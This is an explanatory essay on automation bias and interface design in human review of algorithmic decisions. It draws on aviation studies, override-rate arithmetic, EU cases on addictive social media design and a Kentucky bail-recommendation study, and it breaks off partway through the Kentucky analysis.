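# Automation bias and choice architecture in human oversight of algorithmic systems

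## What automation bias is and how overrides are measured

Automation bias is the tendency of people to rely on an automated output more than its quality warrants, and to discount evidence against it. Researchers first studied it mainly in aviation, where computers monitor the aircraft and recommend actions to pilots, and later in medicine, finance, defence and public administration. It matters wherever an institution uses an algorithm to recommend a decision and relies on a person, the reviewer, to catch its mistakes by accepting or changing the output before it takes effect. This arrangement is usually called a "human in the loop". *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

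A reviewer who accepts almost all of an algorithm's recommendations may have stopped paying attention, or the algorithm may almost always be right. These two cases look the same from outside, and much of the research on automation bias is about how to distinguish them.

### Errors, complacency and aversion

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated output, as when a writer accepts a spell-checker's wrong "correction" of a surname. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it, as when a writer overlooks a typing mistake because no red line appeared under it. The difference matters in practice because a person about to make a commission error has an output to question, while a person about to make an omission error has to look for the problem unprompted.

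Complacency is a related idea, in which people who monitor automation are worse at detecting a system's failures than people who do the same job by hand. Roughly, complacency is about how closely someone watches, while automation bias is about what they then decide. Researchers disagree about whether the two are separate. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, use the terms interchangeably, as earlier reviewers did.

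The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount an algorithm's advice more than its quality warrants. In both, people's trust does not match the system's actual performance, and correcting one can easily cause the other.

### From the control room to the flight simulator

This worry predates the term "automation bias". In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process industries, meaning plants that run a continuous physical or chemical process, with some examples from flight decks. She observed that designers who regard human operators as unreliable automate every task they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails.

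Bainbridge thought people were badly placed both to monitor an automated system and to take over from it. She cited vigilance studies going back to 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working, and operators do not closely monitor a system that has run well for a long time. A classic remedy was to make the operator keep a log, but she remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also pointed out that skills fade without use, and that operators have to take over just when the process is behaving oddly and needs more skill than usual.

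Bainbridge also argued that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task." A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, faster and by more exact criteria, the person cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

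She bases her argument on other people's studies, and not all of it applies to offices and courts. The half-hour limit concerns plant operators, who watch a continuous stream in which failures are rare. It has little bearing on judges or claims doctors, who open one file at a time and must decide each one. But they face the full difficulty of checking a system that their institution bought because it outperforms them.

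In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, with several colleagues, studied automation bias in flight simulators. Their cleanest experiment appears in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic simulator. Half had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions, and the other half had only the flight instruments. The article reports that the computer was very reliable but not perfect, and that the volunteers without it did better, with a much higher response rate.

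The comparison group shows that the errors came from having the aid, because students who read the gauges without help did well. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a NASA report based on the same kind of comparison, concludes that omission errors arise from the situation an aid creates, and that people in general do not show the same complacency without one. It also reports that people who had the aid did modestly better than people who did not on all the events where the aid did not fail, a finding that summaries of this research tend to omit. Whether the aid is worth having therefore depends on how often it fails. An experiment has to include enough failures to measure, so its overall score cannot show whether the aid is worth having in a real cockpit.

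Professional pilots were vulnerable too. In one simulator study, every pilot who received a false alert with an instruction to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced the engine to idle. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots used to computerised cockpits and found that they were also prone to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. Error rates vary widely between experiments. Two aviation studies found more commission errors than omission errors, while a third found an omission rate of 55% and no commission errors at all. There is therefore no general rate of automation bias, only rates for particular tasks, aids and groups of people.

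The two errors also differ in how much harm they do. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, studied the first time an aid fails after a long run of working correctly. Wrong advice reduced people's accuracy much more than missing advice did, presumably because wrong advice also points them towards a particular mistake.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, combined research on complacency and automation bias into a single account centered on attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. In rough outline, when the automated task has been going well, the person's attention drifts to the other tasks. Because nothing bad happens, the drift seems harmless and continues, which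 some researchers call learned carelessness. When the automation finally fails, the person gives little or no thought to the evidence on the display. On this view, automation bias and complacency are overlapping results of the same process.

Laboratory work has since distinguished three ways a commission error can happen. Some people do not look at the contrary evidence, some look at it and discount it, and some look at it without taking it in. Researchers compare the third effect to "looking but not seeing", and it recalls Bainbridge's operator with the log book.

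Parasuraman and Manzey reported that experts show these effects as well as novices, and that training does not prevent them. In an earlier study of two-person crews, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but left omission errors unchanged. A plausible explanation is that trainees can remember to check advice when it arrives, but have no such prompt when the system stays silent.

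### Rival explanations of deference

Attention is only one explanation of why people defer to a machine, and the rivals matter because each suggests a different remedy.

The oldest explanation is that people save effort. Psychologists use the term "cognitive miser" for someone who takes the least demanding route to an acceptable decision, and accepting a recommendation is usually less demanding than working the case out. If this is right, people should defer more when checking is harder, and they do seem to. Romeo and Conti cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2017) in which the difficulty of verifying the automation's output predicted undue trust better than simply having several tasks to do at once. The remedy would be to make recommendations easier to check.

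A second possibility is that people regard the machine as the better judge because they think it is objective or has greater analytical powers than they do. In an experiment by Horowitz and Kahn (2024), described by Romeo and Conti, 9,000 people classified aircraft with the help of AI recommendations. People who began with little trust in AI were reluctant to rely on it however reliable it proved, but once people trusted it, signs of reliability strongly influenced them. In a study of 45 participants, Duan and colleagues (2024) found that people also seem to carry trust from one AI system to the next, but not from one human colleague to another. However, in a study of dermatologists by Küper and colleagues (2025), trust accounted for at most 24.1% of the variation in how far people relied on the system.

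Diffused responsibility is a more social explanation. People put in less effort when they share a task, and they may treat an automated aid as someone sharing it. If so, making people accountable should help, but the evidence for this is weak. Mosier and colleagues found no significant difference when they told pilots that they would have to answer for their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they were told, did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and it may just mean that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments. In the crew study by Skitka and colleagues, pairs were as likely as people working alone to miss what the automation missed and to follow it when it was wrong.

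According to the last explanation, there is little bias to explain, because relying on a tool that is nearly always right is sensible even if it occasionally leads to a bad miss. Suppose an algorithm is right 99 times in 100, and a proper check takes ten minutes and never fails. The reviewer then has to spend an average of 1,000 minutes, almost 17 hours, for each error found. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm an error does and who suffers it. The reviewer has to do the checking, but the harm usually falls on a patient or an applicant, so deference can be rational for the reviewer and still bad for the people the reviewer is supposed to protect.

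Rational reliance cannot fully explain why people defer to automation. The students in the 1999 experiment could check the automated aid by glancing at gauges that students without the aid read successfully. Rational reliance is harder to dismiss as an explanation in an office where checking means reading a long file, and evidence from flight simulators is not enough to justify calling low override rates there a "bias".

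### What 35 recent experiments add

Most of these experiments predate modern AI, so their findings may not hold for current systems. Romeo and Conti's review in *AI & Society* is the most direct attempt to check whether they do. They searched for quantitative experiments published in peer-reviewed journals between January 2015 and April 2025 and kept 35, with 19,774 participants in all. Healthcare was the most common setting, with 11 studies. The rest ranged from loan decisions and hiring to police work and the control of uncrewed vehicles.

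They conclude that trust and task complexity are the most important causes of over-reliance. Heavy workload and time pressure make it worse, as does a good first impression of the system. In a study by Nourani and colleagues (2022), people who saw the system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. People who know the subject are less prone to over-reliance, but not immune. In the aircraft study by Horowitz and Kahn, people who knew very little about AI tended to avoid its advice, those who knew a moderate amount relied on it too heavily, and the most knowledgeable came closest to relying on it when they should.

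The review found little support for some popular remedies. Explanations of how the AI reached its answer often raised trust without helping people notice wrong answers. Romeo and Conti also say that accountability lacks empirical support as a remedy, but their evidence is thin, chiefly one hiring experiment with 93 participants by Kupfer and colleagues (2023) and a doubt that Lyell and Coiera had already raised. A warning did help in the same experiment. Participants told about possible system errors checked the recommendations more thoroughly, and thorough checking was associated with more accurate decisions.

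Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. Their participants instead showed confirmation bias, following an algorithm when it agreed with their beliefs and doubting it when it did not. In one of these studies, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), people deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts were more willing to act on a low algorithmic score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than a Dutch-sounding one. Romeo and Conti answer that confirmation bias alone cannot explain why people follow wrong advice they say they distrust. That seems fair, but a reviewer who defers selectively is a different problem from one who always defers, and an average over all cases would hide the difference.

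The experiments in the review mostly measured automation bias as agreement with wrong recommendations, a limitation that matters for everything that follows. Such agreement shows how often people fail to catch an error but not how often they reject good advice, so a remedy that made people suspicious of everything would score well.

### Defaults and friction on the reviewer's screen

Several of the causes above come from the reviewer's working conditions, which somebody designed. Choice architecture is the way options are presented, ordered and made easy or hard to choose. A default is the outcome if the person does nothing or takes the easiest step. Friction is the time, effort or justification a choice requires. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes a written reason, acceptance is the default and rejection has more friction.

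Researchers on automation bias noticed early that interface design affects the bias, though they usually did not call it choice architecture. A systematic review of 74 studies, summarised in Ethical Psychology (2026), lists several influences on the bias, including where advice appears on the screen, whether the system updates the confidence level it displays, and whether it gives information or a recommendation. The evidence on position is mixed. One study found that people were more likely to follow prominently displayed advice, whether it was right or wrong, while another treated the effect as minor.

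Romeo and Conti describe a hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues in which some participants saw a single matching score for each candidate and others saw separate scores for education, skills and personality. The single score led people to check less but did not make their decisions significantly worse. Agudo and colleagues (2024) found that timing also matters. When people judged a defendant's guilt, those who saw the AI's assessment before forming their own view were more likely to go along with it when it was wrong. Cognitive forcing makes reviewers think before they rely on advice, and one form has them record their own judgment before the AI's suggestion appears.

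Changing the screen design can lead people to override an algorithm more or less often without making them better at choosing which outputs to override, so the number of overrides does not measure how well they choose.

### What an override rate leaves out

An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the algorithm's output, and the override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that the reviewer overrides. The rate is the easiest figure for an institution to collect because it requires only a log of the algorithm's recommendations and the reviewer's decisions.

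Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a claim. Let *a* be the algorithm's accuracy, the share of its outputs that are right. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and *f* the false override rate, the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides. Overrides come from both groups, so:

override rate = *af* + (1 − *a*)*d*

With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output always gives the right decision, and overriding a right output always gives a wrong one. The final decision is right when the reviewer leaves a right output alone or overrides a wrong one:

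final accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

For example, an algorithm that is right 90% of the time and handles 1,000 cases produces 900 right outputs and 100 wrong ones. One reviewer overrides a tenth of each group (*d* = *f* = 0.10), as someone picking cases at random would. That makes 90 overrides of right outputs and 10 of wrong ones, an override rate of 10%. Of the final decisions, 810 + 10 = 820 are right, compared with 900 for the algorithm alone. Another reviewer overrides a fifth of the wrong outputs and none of the right ones (*d* = 0.20, *f* = 0). This reviewer overrides 20 cases, or 2%, and 920 final decisions are right.

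The reviewer who overrode the system in 10% of cases lowered accuracy from 90% to 82%, while the one who overrode it in 2% raised accuracy to 92%. Judged by override rate alone, the first reviewer would seem to be exercising independent judgment and the second to be approving the system's outputs without scrutiny.

| Reviewer's behaviour (*a* = 0.90) | *d* | *f* | Override rate | Final accuracy |
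|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 90% |
| Overrides at random | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10% | 82% |
| Catches few errors, spoils nothing | 0.20 | 0 | 2% | 92% |
| Catches most errors, spoils some right outputs | 0.90 | 0.10 | 18% | 90% |
| Catches every error, spoils nothing | 1.00 | 0 | 10% | 100% |

The random reviewer and the perfect one have the same override rate. The reviewer who catches nine errors in ten would do very well in an experiment that measured only agreement with wrong advice, but doesn't reduce the total number of errors, because this reviewer corrects 90 and introduces 90 new ones.

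Without review, accuracy is *a*. Review improves on that only if the reviewer corrects more errors than he or she introduces:

(1 − *a*)*d* > *af*

So *d* must be more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times *f*. If an algorithm is right 90% of the time, the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. At 99%, the factor is ninety-nine. This illustrates Bainbridge's impossible task, because as a system becomes more accurate, its reviewer must be better at telling wrong outputs from right ones to be of any use.

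The condition also means that more than half of all overrides must be correct, which an auditor can check. An institution can learn whether review helps or hurts on average by reopening a random sample of its overrides and working out who was right. To learn the detection rate, it also has to reopen a sample of accepted outputs, because those include the errors that the reviewer missed.

A low detection rate, even when properly measured, does not prove automation bias. Suppose a reviewer working alone would be right 80% of the time, on easy and hard cases alike. Always following their own judgment would give a *d* of 0.80, an *f* of 0.20 and a final accuracy of 80%, while always deferring to the algorithm would give 90%. A reviewer who cannot tell which of their disagreements with the algorithm are correct therefore does best to defer every time, and will catch none of its errors. To call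 that reviewer biased, one would have to show that evidence for separating correct disagreements from mistaken ones was available with reasonable effort and went unused. The flight simulator experiments could show something close to this because they included a group that worked without the aid, which few institutions have.

The formulas weight every error equally, which is often wrong. Suppose each error the random reviewer corrects would have done ten times the harm of each error the reviewer introduces. Then 10 corrections slightly outweigh 90 new mistakes, and overriding at random is better than never overriding. Overrides also do less good when a question has more than two possible answers, because a reviewer can rightly reject the algorithm's output and still choose another wrong answer.

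The formulas also cover only the outputs that reach a reviewer. Many systems flag some cases and let the rest through. If reviewers see only the flagged cases, the problems the system missed never enter the calculation, so an institution can report an excellent detection rate without counting its omission errors.

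## How social media design steers users, and the comparison with reviewers

Social media companies can change what people do by changing an app's layout, because people often take whichever option needs the least effort. Shops used the same tendency long before the internet by putting sweets beside the checkout. The apps rarely forbid anything, and a user can still close the app, switch off its notifications, refuse tracking or look for a particular friend's posts.

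A reviewer's screen could steer the reviewer much as social media design steers users. If so, an institution can leave the reviewer's power to override the algorithm intact and still design the screen so that the reviewer hardly ever uses it. Social media can show how this might happen because researchers have run experiments on live platforms and European regulators have examined the designs feature by feature.

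### Steering without removing options

Ranking affects what users see because nobody reads everything. If a user has 500 new posts and looks at only 50, the ranking determines which 450 they miss, even though those posts are still available. Facebook and Instagram also show the ranked feed by default, so users get it unless they switch away from it. Users' behavior in turn affects the ranking. According to the European Commission's press release *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (2026), the more a TikTok user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the algorithm recommends.

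Autoplay changes what happens when a user does nothing. The next video starts automatically, whereas without autoplay the session ends unless the user chooses another video. Users can stop or continue in either design. An endless feed has a similar effect because it removes the bottom of the page, which was a natural place to consider whether to go on. Notifications give people who have already stopped a reason to open the app again.

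Consent screens steer users mostly through friction. A lopsided screen has a large button for accepting all tracking and a small link to a settings page where the user can refuse it. If accepting takes one second and refusing takes twenty, someone who sees ten such screens a day spends ten seconds accepting everything or more than three minutes refusing everything. Many people will not spend the extra time every day for a benefit they cannot see.

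Designers and regulators use the term "dark pattern" for an interface that steers users towards choices that serve the provider against the users' own interests. Mohanlal (2025), writing for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, reported that Facebook makes it extremely complicated for users to delete their accounts, a pattern called a "roach motel" because getting in is easy and getting out is hard. The investigation also covered Snapchat, TikTok and three shopping and travel sites, and EDRi's *New research shows online platforms use manipulative design to influence users* (2025) describes the investigation's findings as possible breaches of EU law. However, this was exploratory work by a campaigning organisation, and it catalogued designs without showing how many people each one diverts.

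### Yeung's hypernudge

The legal scholar Karen Yeung proposed a theory of this kind of steering in *‘Hypernudge’* (2017). A nudge, in the sense Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made popular, is a way of presenting options that pushes people towards one of them without banning the others or making them much more expensive. Sweets at the checkout are a nudge, and every customer gets the same one. Yeung calls it a hypernudge when a company's software finds correlations in data about each person that nobody would otherwise notice, uses them to decide what each person sees, and keeps adjusting as the person responds.

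She separates systems that decide automatically from systems that guide a person who then decides, and her paper is about guidance. She treats guidance itself as a form of regulation, because it shapes the information people see and directs their attention towards what the "choice architect" prefers. She also argues that telling people about the technique and getting their consent does not settle whether it is legitimate.

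Yeung's distinction matters for human review because institutions often present "the algorithm only advises" as a reassurance. If she is right, advice can govern the outcome too, so one has to look at how the institution presents it before taking comfort in a person having made the final click. But her argument is theoretical, so it cannot show how strong the steering is in any given case.

### What happened when researchers changed the feed

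The most direct evidence on ranking comes from the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) assigned a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to feeds that showed the newest posts first instead of the default ranking. These users could still scroll for as long as they liked, but they were less active on the platforms and spent substantially less time on them.

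The newest-first feed had mixed effects. Guess and colleagues also found that it showed users more political content and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, but less content on Facebook that was uncivil or contained slurs. A feed has to have some order, and no order is neutral. Putting the newest posts first, for example, favours whoever posts most often. Similarly, taking away an algorithm's recommendation leaves reviewers with their own habits and errors.

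The experiment was part of a larger collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns both platforms. In two related experiments, researchers showed Facebook users less content from politically like-minded sources and less reshared content, respectively. According to the Niskanen Center's podcast page *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, none of the three changes altered people's political attitudes. All three experiments involved a single company and the same election, so they cannot rule out slower effects or effects elsewhere.

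The results suggest that ranking strongly affects what people do in an app but has much less effect on what they believe. Reviewers, too, can click "approve" without believing that the system is right. A caseworker can think a risk score is worthless and still accept it repeatedly. Romeo and Conti observed something similar in people who follow wrong advice that they say they distrust. So an institution cannot determine from its reviewers' opinions of the system whether they are deferring to it.

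### Why clicks are poor evidence of what people want

Users' continued watching does not prove that they are getting what they want, though a platform might argue that it does. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model to show why. In their model, the platform tries to make its users as well off as possible but can see only their behaviour. The users have inconsistent preferences, so what they choose in the moment can differ from what they actually want.

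A simpler calculation than theirs shows the problem. Suppose someone opens a video app to see what friends have posted, which takes ten minutes. Each of those minutes is worth one point more to them than whatever else they would be doing. After that the good videos run out, but the person does not stop straight away, and every extra minute costs half a point in lost sleep. If the person stays for *k* extra minutes:

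time the company records = 10 + *k* minutes

value to the user = 10 − 0.5*k* points

With no extra minutes, the company records 10 minutes of use and the user gains 10 points. If a redesign keeps the user watching for another 10 minutes, recorded time doubles and the user's gain falls to 5 points. At 20 extra minutes, recorded time has tripled and the user gains nothing. Beyond that point, anyone who foresees how long they will keep watching will delete the app, so recorded time rises steadily to 30 minutes and then drops to zero.

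In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, some users have long sessions but get very little out of them, and some changes to a platform steadily raise engagement until users abruptly quit "cold turkey".

More watching can also be good for the user. Suppose the company had found twenty more minutes of videos as good as the first ten. Recorded time would again have risen from 10 minutes to 30, but the user's gain would have risen from 10 points to 30. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that whether more engagement makes users happier depends on what kind of change in the content caused it.

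Override rates have the same weakness, because the log does not show why they rise or fall. Asking people directly also has problems, since many people say they want documentaries but are happier watching football. Still, a platform that asks has a second source of information to compare with the clicks, just as an institution that rechecks a sample of accepted outputs has one to compare with its override rates.

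### Article 25 and the addictive-design cases

European law has tried to address this through the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services. Article 25 bars online platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed choices. Recital 67, part of the explanatory preamble, describes dark patterns as practices that distort people's choices "either on purpose or in effect", so a design can count as one even if the company never meant to trick anyone.

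The article applies only to online platforms, and its second paragraph excludes practices already covered by the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices or its data protection regulation. A consent screen for personal data therefore falls largely under data protection law.

The European Commission's large cases about addictive design also rest on a different part of the Act. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the Commission's latest TikTok case relies on Articles 34 and 35, which require very large platforms to assess the risks they create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. *TikTok under the DSA* (2026), a commentary from the University of Luxembourg, notes that Article 34 covers risks from a platform's design and functioning as well as from particular posts. The Commission can therefore challenge an endless feed without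 proving that it deceives anyone.

The European Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024. In its preliminary findings, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), it objects to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender system. It says users slip into "autopilot mode" as the app keeps rewarding them with new content. TikTok offers tools for limiting screen time, but the Commission considers them ineffective because they are easy to dismiss and add little friction. It wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce screen-time breaks that work and adapt its recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

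In July 2026 the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs* (2026) reports that Meta's time-management tools are on by default for teenagers, but that the Commission still found them too easy to dismiss. A protective default evidently does not help much if users can dismiss it with one tap. The Commission suggested switching off autoplay and infinite scroll by default. Meta disagreed and pointed to its Teen Accounts, which, according to Engadget's *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal* (2026), let parents block access at night and cap daily use at 15 minutes. The Commission says parental controls work only for parents with the time and skill to set them up.

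The Commission's newest findings, from 6 November 2026, are about what TikTok's "For You" feed shows people once it has data on their interests. The Commission found that the app's "not interested" button might not be enough to change the feed. It suggested that TikTok could stop using viewing time as a signal and rely more on users' explicit preferences, according to an AFP report in Khaleej Times, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). This suggestion is close to Kleinberg and colleagues' argument about clicks. TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control, according to NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes* (2026).

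All these findings are preliminary. The companies can inspect the Commission's files and respond, and a final decision against them could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

Five days after the "For You" findings, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. Its Article 10 would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces to every trader with an online interface (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, 2026), so consumer law would count scrolling on as a choice that a trader can unfairly influence. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions.

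The European Commission wants to let users switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026), the Belgian MEP Kathleen Van Brempt objects that an off switch hidden in the settings puts all the responsibility on the user, when the design exists to undermine that user's choice. Her group wants the features to be off by default until someone asks for them.

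The existing Article 25 and the proposed Article 10 would do little for a reviewer. Article 25 protects people who use online platforms and Article 10 would protect consumers, but a caseworker using software that her employer bought is neither. Her software could use a layout that would be illegal in a shopping app without breaching either rule.

### The comparison as a set of claims

The claim that reviewers are like social media users is too vague to test. It is more useful to split it into six claims, some of which could be true and others false.

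1. The recommendation acts as a default. The next video plays unless the user stops it, and the algorithm's recommendation stands unless the reviewer changes it. If this is right, adding a recommendation to information that reviewers already had should change their decisions, even though they know nothing more about the case.

2. Disagreeing costs more than agreeing. A user can accept tracking with one click and has to work to refuse it. For a reviewer, the extra cost of an override may be a written reason or a supervisor's signature. If the extra effort matters, making overrides easier should produce more of them. Whether the extra ones are any good is a separate question.

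3. Volume wears down attention. A feed has no end, and a reviewer's queue may not have one either. The claim predicts that the same reviewer will catch fewer errors under a heavy load than under a light one, and fewer after many approval requests than after a handful. This decline with repeated requests is approval fatigue.

4. The operator measures speed rather than quality. Platforms record minutes because minutes are easy to record, and institutions record closed cases for the same reason. Evidence for this would be targets for cases per hour in a place where nobody reopens accepted outputs to see whether they were right.

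5. The operator treats a click as consent or as review. A platform can point to the "accept" button as proof that the user agreed to tracking. An institution can point to the "approve" button as proof that a person examined the case. The claim is easiest to check where records show how long the reviewer had the file open, or whether the reviewer opened it at all.

6. Blame falls on the individual. Someone who scrolls until two in the morning should have used the screen-time tool, and a reviewer who signed a wrong decision should have read the file. To test this, one would look at who had to answer for a failure once it became public, and whether anybody asked about the workload or the software.

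Experiments can test the claims about defaults, effort and volume because these concern what reviewers do. The claims about measurement, consent and blame concern institutions, so evidence on them is more likely to be in court records, contracts and staff targets. Even if all the institutional claims were true of an institution, its reviewers could still catch most errors.

High volume also affects social media users and reviewers differently. Users complain that they cannot stop looking at a feed, whereas reviewers facing a long queue of cases lose attention and stop looking too soon. Carrying on is easy in both situations, but a remedy for one could be useless for the other. A break after every fifty videos might lead a user to stop watching, but a reviewer will return from the break to the same queue.

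### Where the comparison may fail

Unlike people watching videos, reviewers have an employer who pays them to make these decisions, usually trains them, and can ask them to explain what they did. This should make them harder to steer. The institution can also allow more time per case or include cases with known errors to see who catches them, remedies that platform users don't have. However, the early evidence on training and accountability was not very encouraging. Employment can also push reviewers towards accepting the algorithm's output, because a reviewer with a daily target can't stop when tired of the task, as a user can with a feed.

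Reviewers also make decisions about other people. A user who loses an evening to videos feels it the next morning and may eventually quit, as the users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model do. A reviewer who wrongly accepts a refusal of benefits may never hear of it again. Reviewers therefore get much less warning from their own experience that something is wrong, which is a reason to worry more about them than about scrollers. The idea of a dark pattern also fits reviewers less well, because a dark pattern works against the interests of the person using the screen, whereas a one-click "approve" button may suit a busy reviewer very well while harming the applicant.

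A more serious problem for the comparison is that reviewers may do well to defer. When the algorithm is more accurate than the reviewer, and the reviewer cannot tell which disagreements to trust, a design that pushes the reviewer to accept everything leads to better decisions than the reviewer would make alone. This would be strong steering, but of the helpful kind that Thaler and Sunstein had in mind. The case against a default therefore requires showing that it changes reviewers' decisions, and also that the decisions got worse or that reviewers missed errors they could have caught with reasonable effort. This can be checked in many kinds of review because there is a right answer to compare with, whereas there is no such answer for how many videos a person should have watched.

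Social media companies earn money from attention, and an EU official quoted by Khaleej Times admitted that the TikTok case targets the company's engagement-based business model. The designers of an office system may have had no such motive. An institution might demand a written reason for every override because its auditors wanted a record of unusual decisions, and discourage overrides only by accident. Under Recital 67, a distorting effect is enough, and nobody has to prove a purpose. That seems right with regard to harm, because the applicant is no better off if the layout was an accident. Intent matters more for the remedy, because an institution that made an honest mistake may fix the form once someone points it out, while one that saves money on every accepted refusal has a reason to leave it unchanged.

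Finally, an ordinary review system lacks most of what makes Yeung's hypernudge "hyper". A social media feed adapts to the person it steers, and steers them better the longer they watch. A typical risk score adapts to the applicant, but the reviewer sees the same layout as every colleague, and the software does not learn which wording gets that reviewer to click "accept". A supplier could build a system that learned this from logs institutions already keep, but none of the six claims depends on it. A fixed default, an extra form and a long queue are much cruder tools than TikTok's recommender system, and if they steer reviewers strongly, it will be for simpler reasons than the ones Yeung had in mind.

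## Kentucky bail judges: the effect of adding a recommendation to a risk score

If a recommendation acts as a default, adding one should change reviewers' decisions even when it adds no new information about the case. This is hard to check because institutions usually introduce a risk score and a recommendation together. Kentucky introduced them separately. Its bail judges already had access to each defendant's risk level when a June 2011 state law added a recommendation in some cases but not others. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used that law to measure the effect of the recommendation alone.

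Bail sets the conditions on which an arrested person can leave jail before trial. The judge should choose the mildest conditions that will protect the public and bring the defendant back to court. People who cannot pay money bail stay in jail although no court has convicted them. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) describes how police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested Keith White in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. White could not pay it and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

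### Predictions and recommendations

A prediction is an estimate of how likely something is, such as a defendant missing a court date or committing another offence. A recommendation is advice about what to do, such as releasing the defendant without money bail. To turn a prediction into a recommendation, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, so two states could use the same score and still give their judges opposite advice about the same defendant.

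Kentucky's score came from a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions. A total of 0 to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A defendant with another case pending (7 points), no verified local address (2), earlier misdemeanour convictions (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) would score 13, which is moderate risk. If the same person had also once missed a court date for a criminal traffic offence, the score would be 14, which is high risk.

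A pretrial officer, who was a court employee, worked out the defendant's risk score and telephoned a judge within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival at the jail. The judge heard about the defendant and the alleged offence, and decided on bail in a few minutes. Officers told judges only the risk level, so a judge did not know whether a "moderate" defendant had 6 points or 13.

The 2011 law kept the same checklist but added a recommendation of no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk."

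The recommendation differed greatly from what judges had been doing. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but before the law, judges had released defendants without money bail, which Albright calls a lenient decision, in only 32% of cases. She calculates that a recommendation matching existing practice would have covered only scores below 4, rather than all scores below 14. The legislature chose the higher cut-off because it wanted fewer people in jail.

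### What the recommendation changed

Comparing decisions before and after June 2011 is not enough, because judges might have become more lenient anyway. Albright therefore uses a method called difference-in-differences. The high-risk cases never received a recommendation, so they show what else was changing at the time:

effect = (change in low- and moderate-risk cases) − (change in high-risk cases)

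Her data cover about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, when the checklist stayed the same. She leaves out many minor offences because the law also required police to issue citations for them instead of making arrests, which would have changed the mix of people before the judges. In the remaining low- and moderate-risk cases, the recommendation raised the share of lenient decisions by 15 percentage points from a starting rate of 31%, an increase of about half. The share rose at every score from 0 to 13.

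The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the law, and there are less than three months of data from before the law to test this. Defendants with 2 points also differ greatly from those with 18. For a closer comparison, Albright looks at defendants just on either side of the cut-off, with 13 and 14 points. These defendants are nearly alike, but judges received a recommendation only for those with 13.

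After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be lenient just below the cut-off than just above it. The recommendation cannot explain the whole gap, because judges also heard "moderate" instead of "high" for defendants just below the cut-off, and defendants just above it were more likely to have a previous felony conviction. But both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one, a method called difference-in-discontinuities, leaves 6.2 percentage points. Judges were lenient with 16% of defendants who had a risk score of 14, so this is an increase of about 40%.

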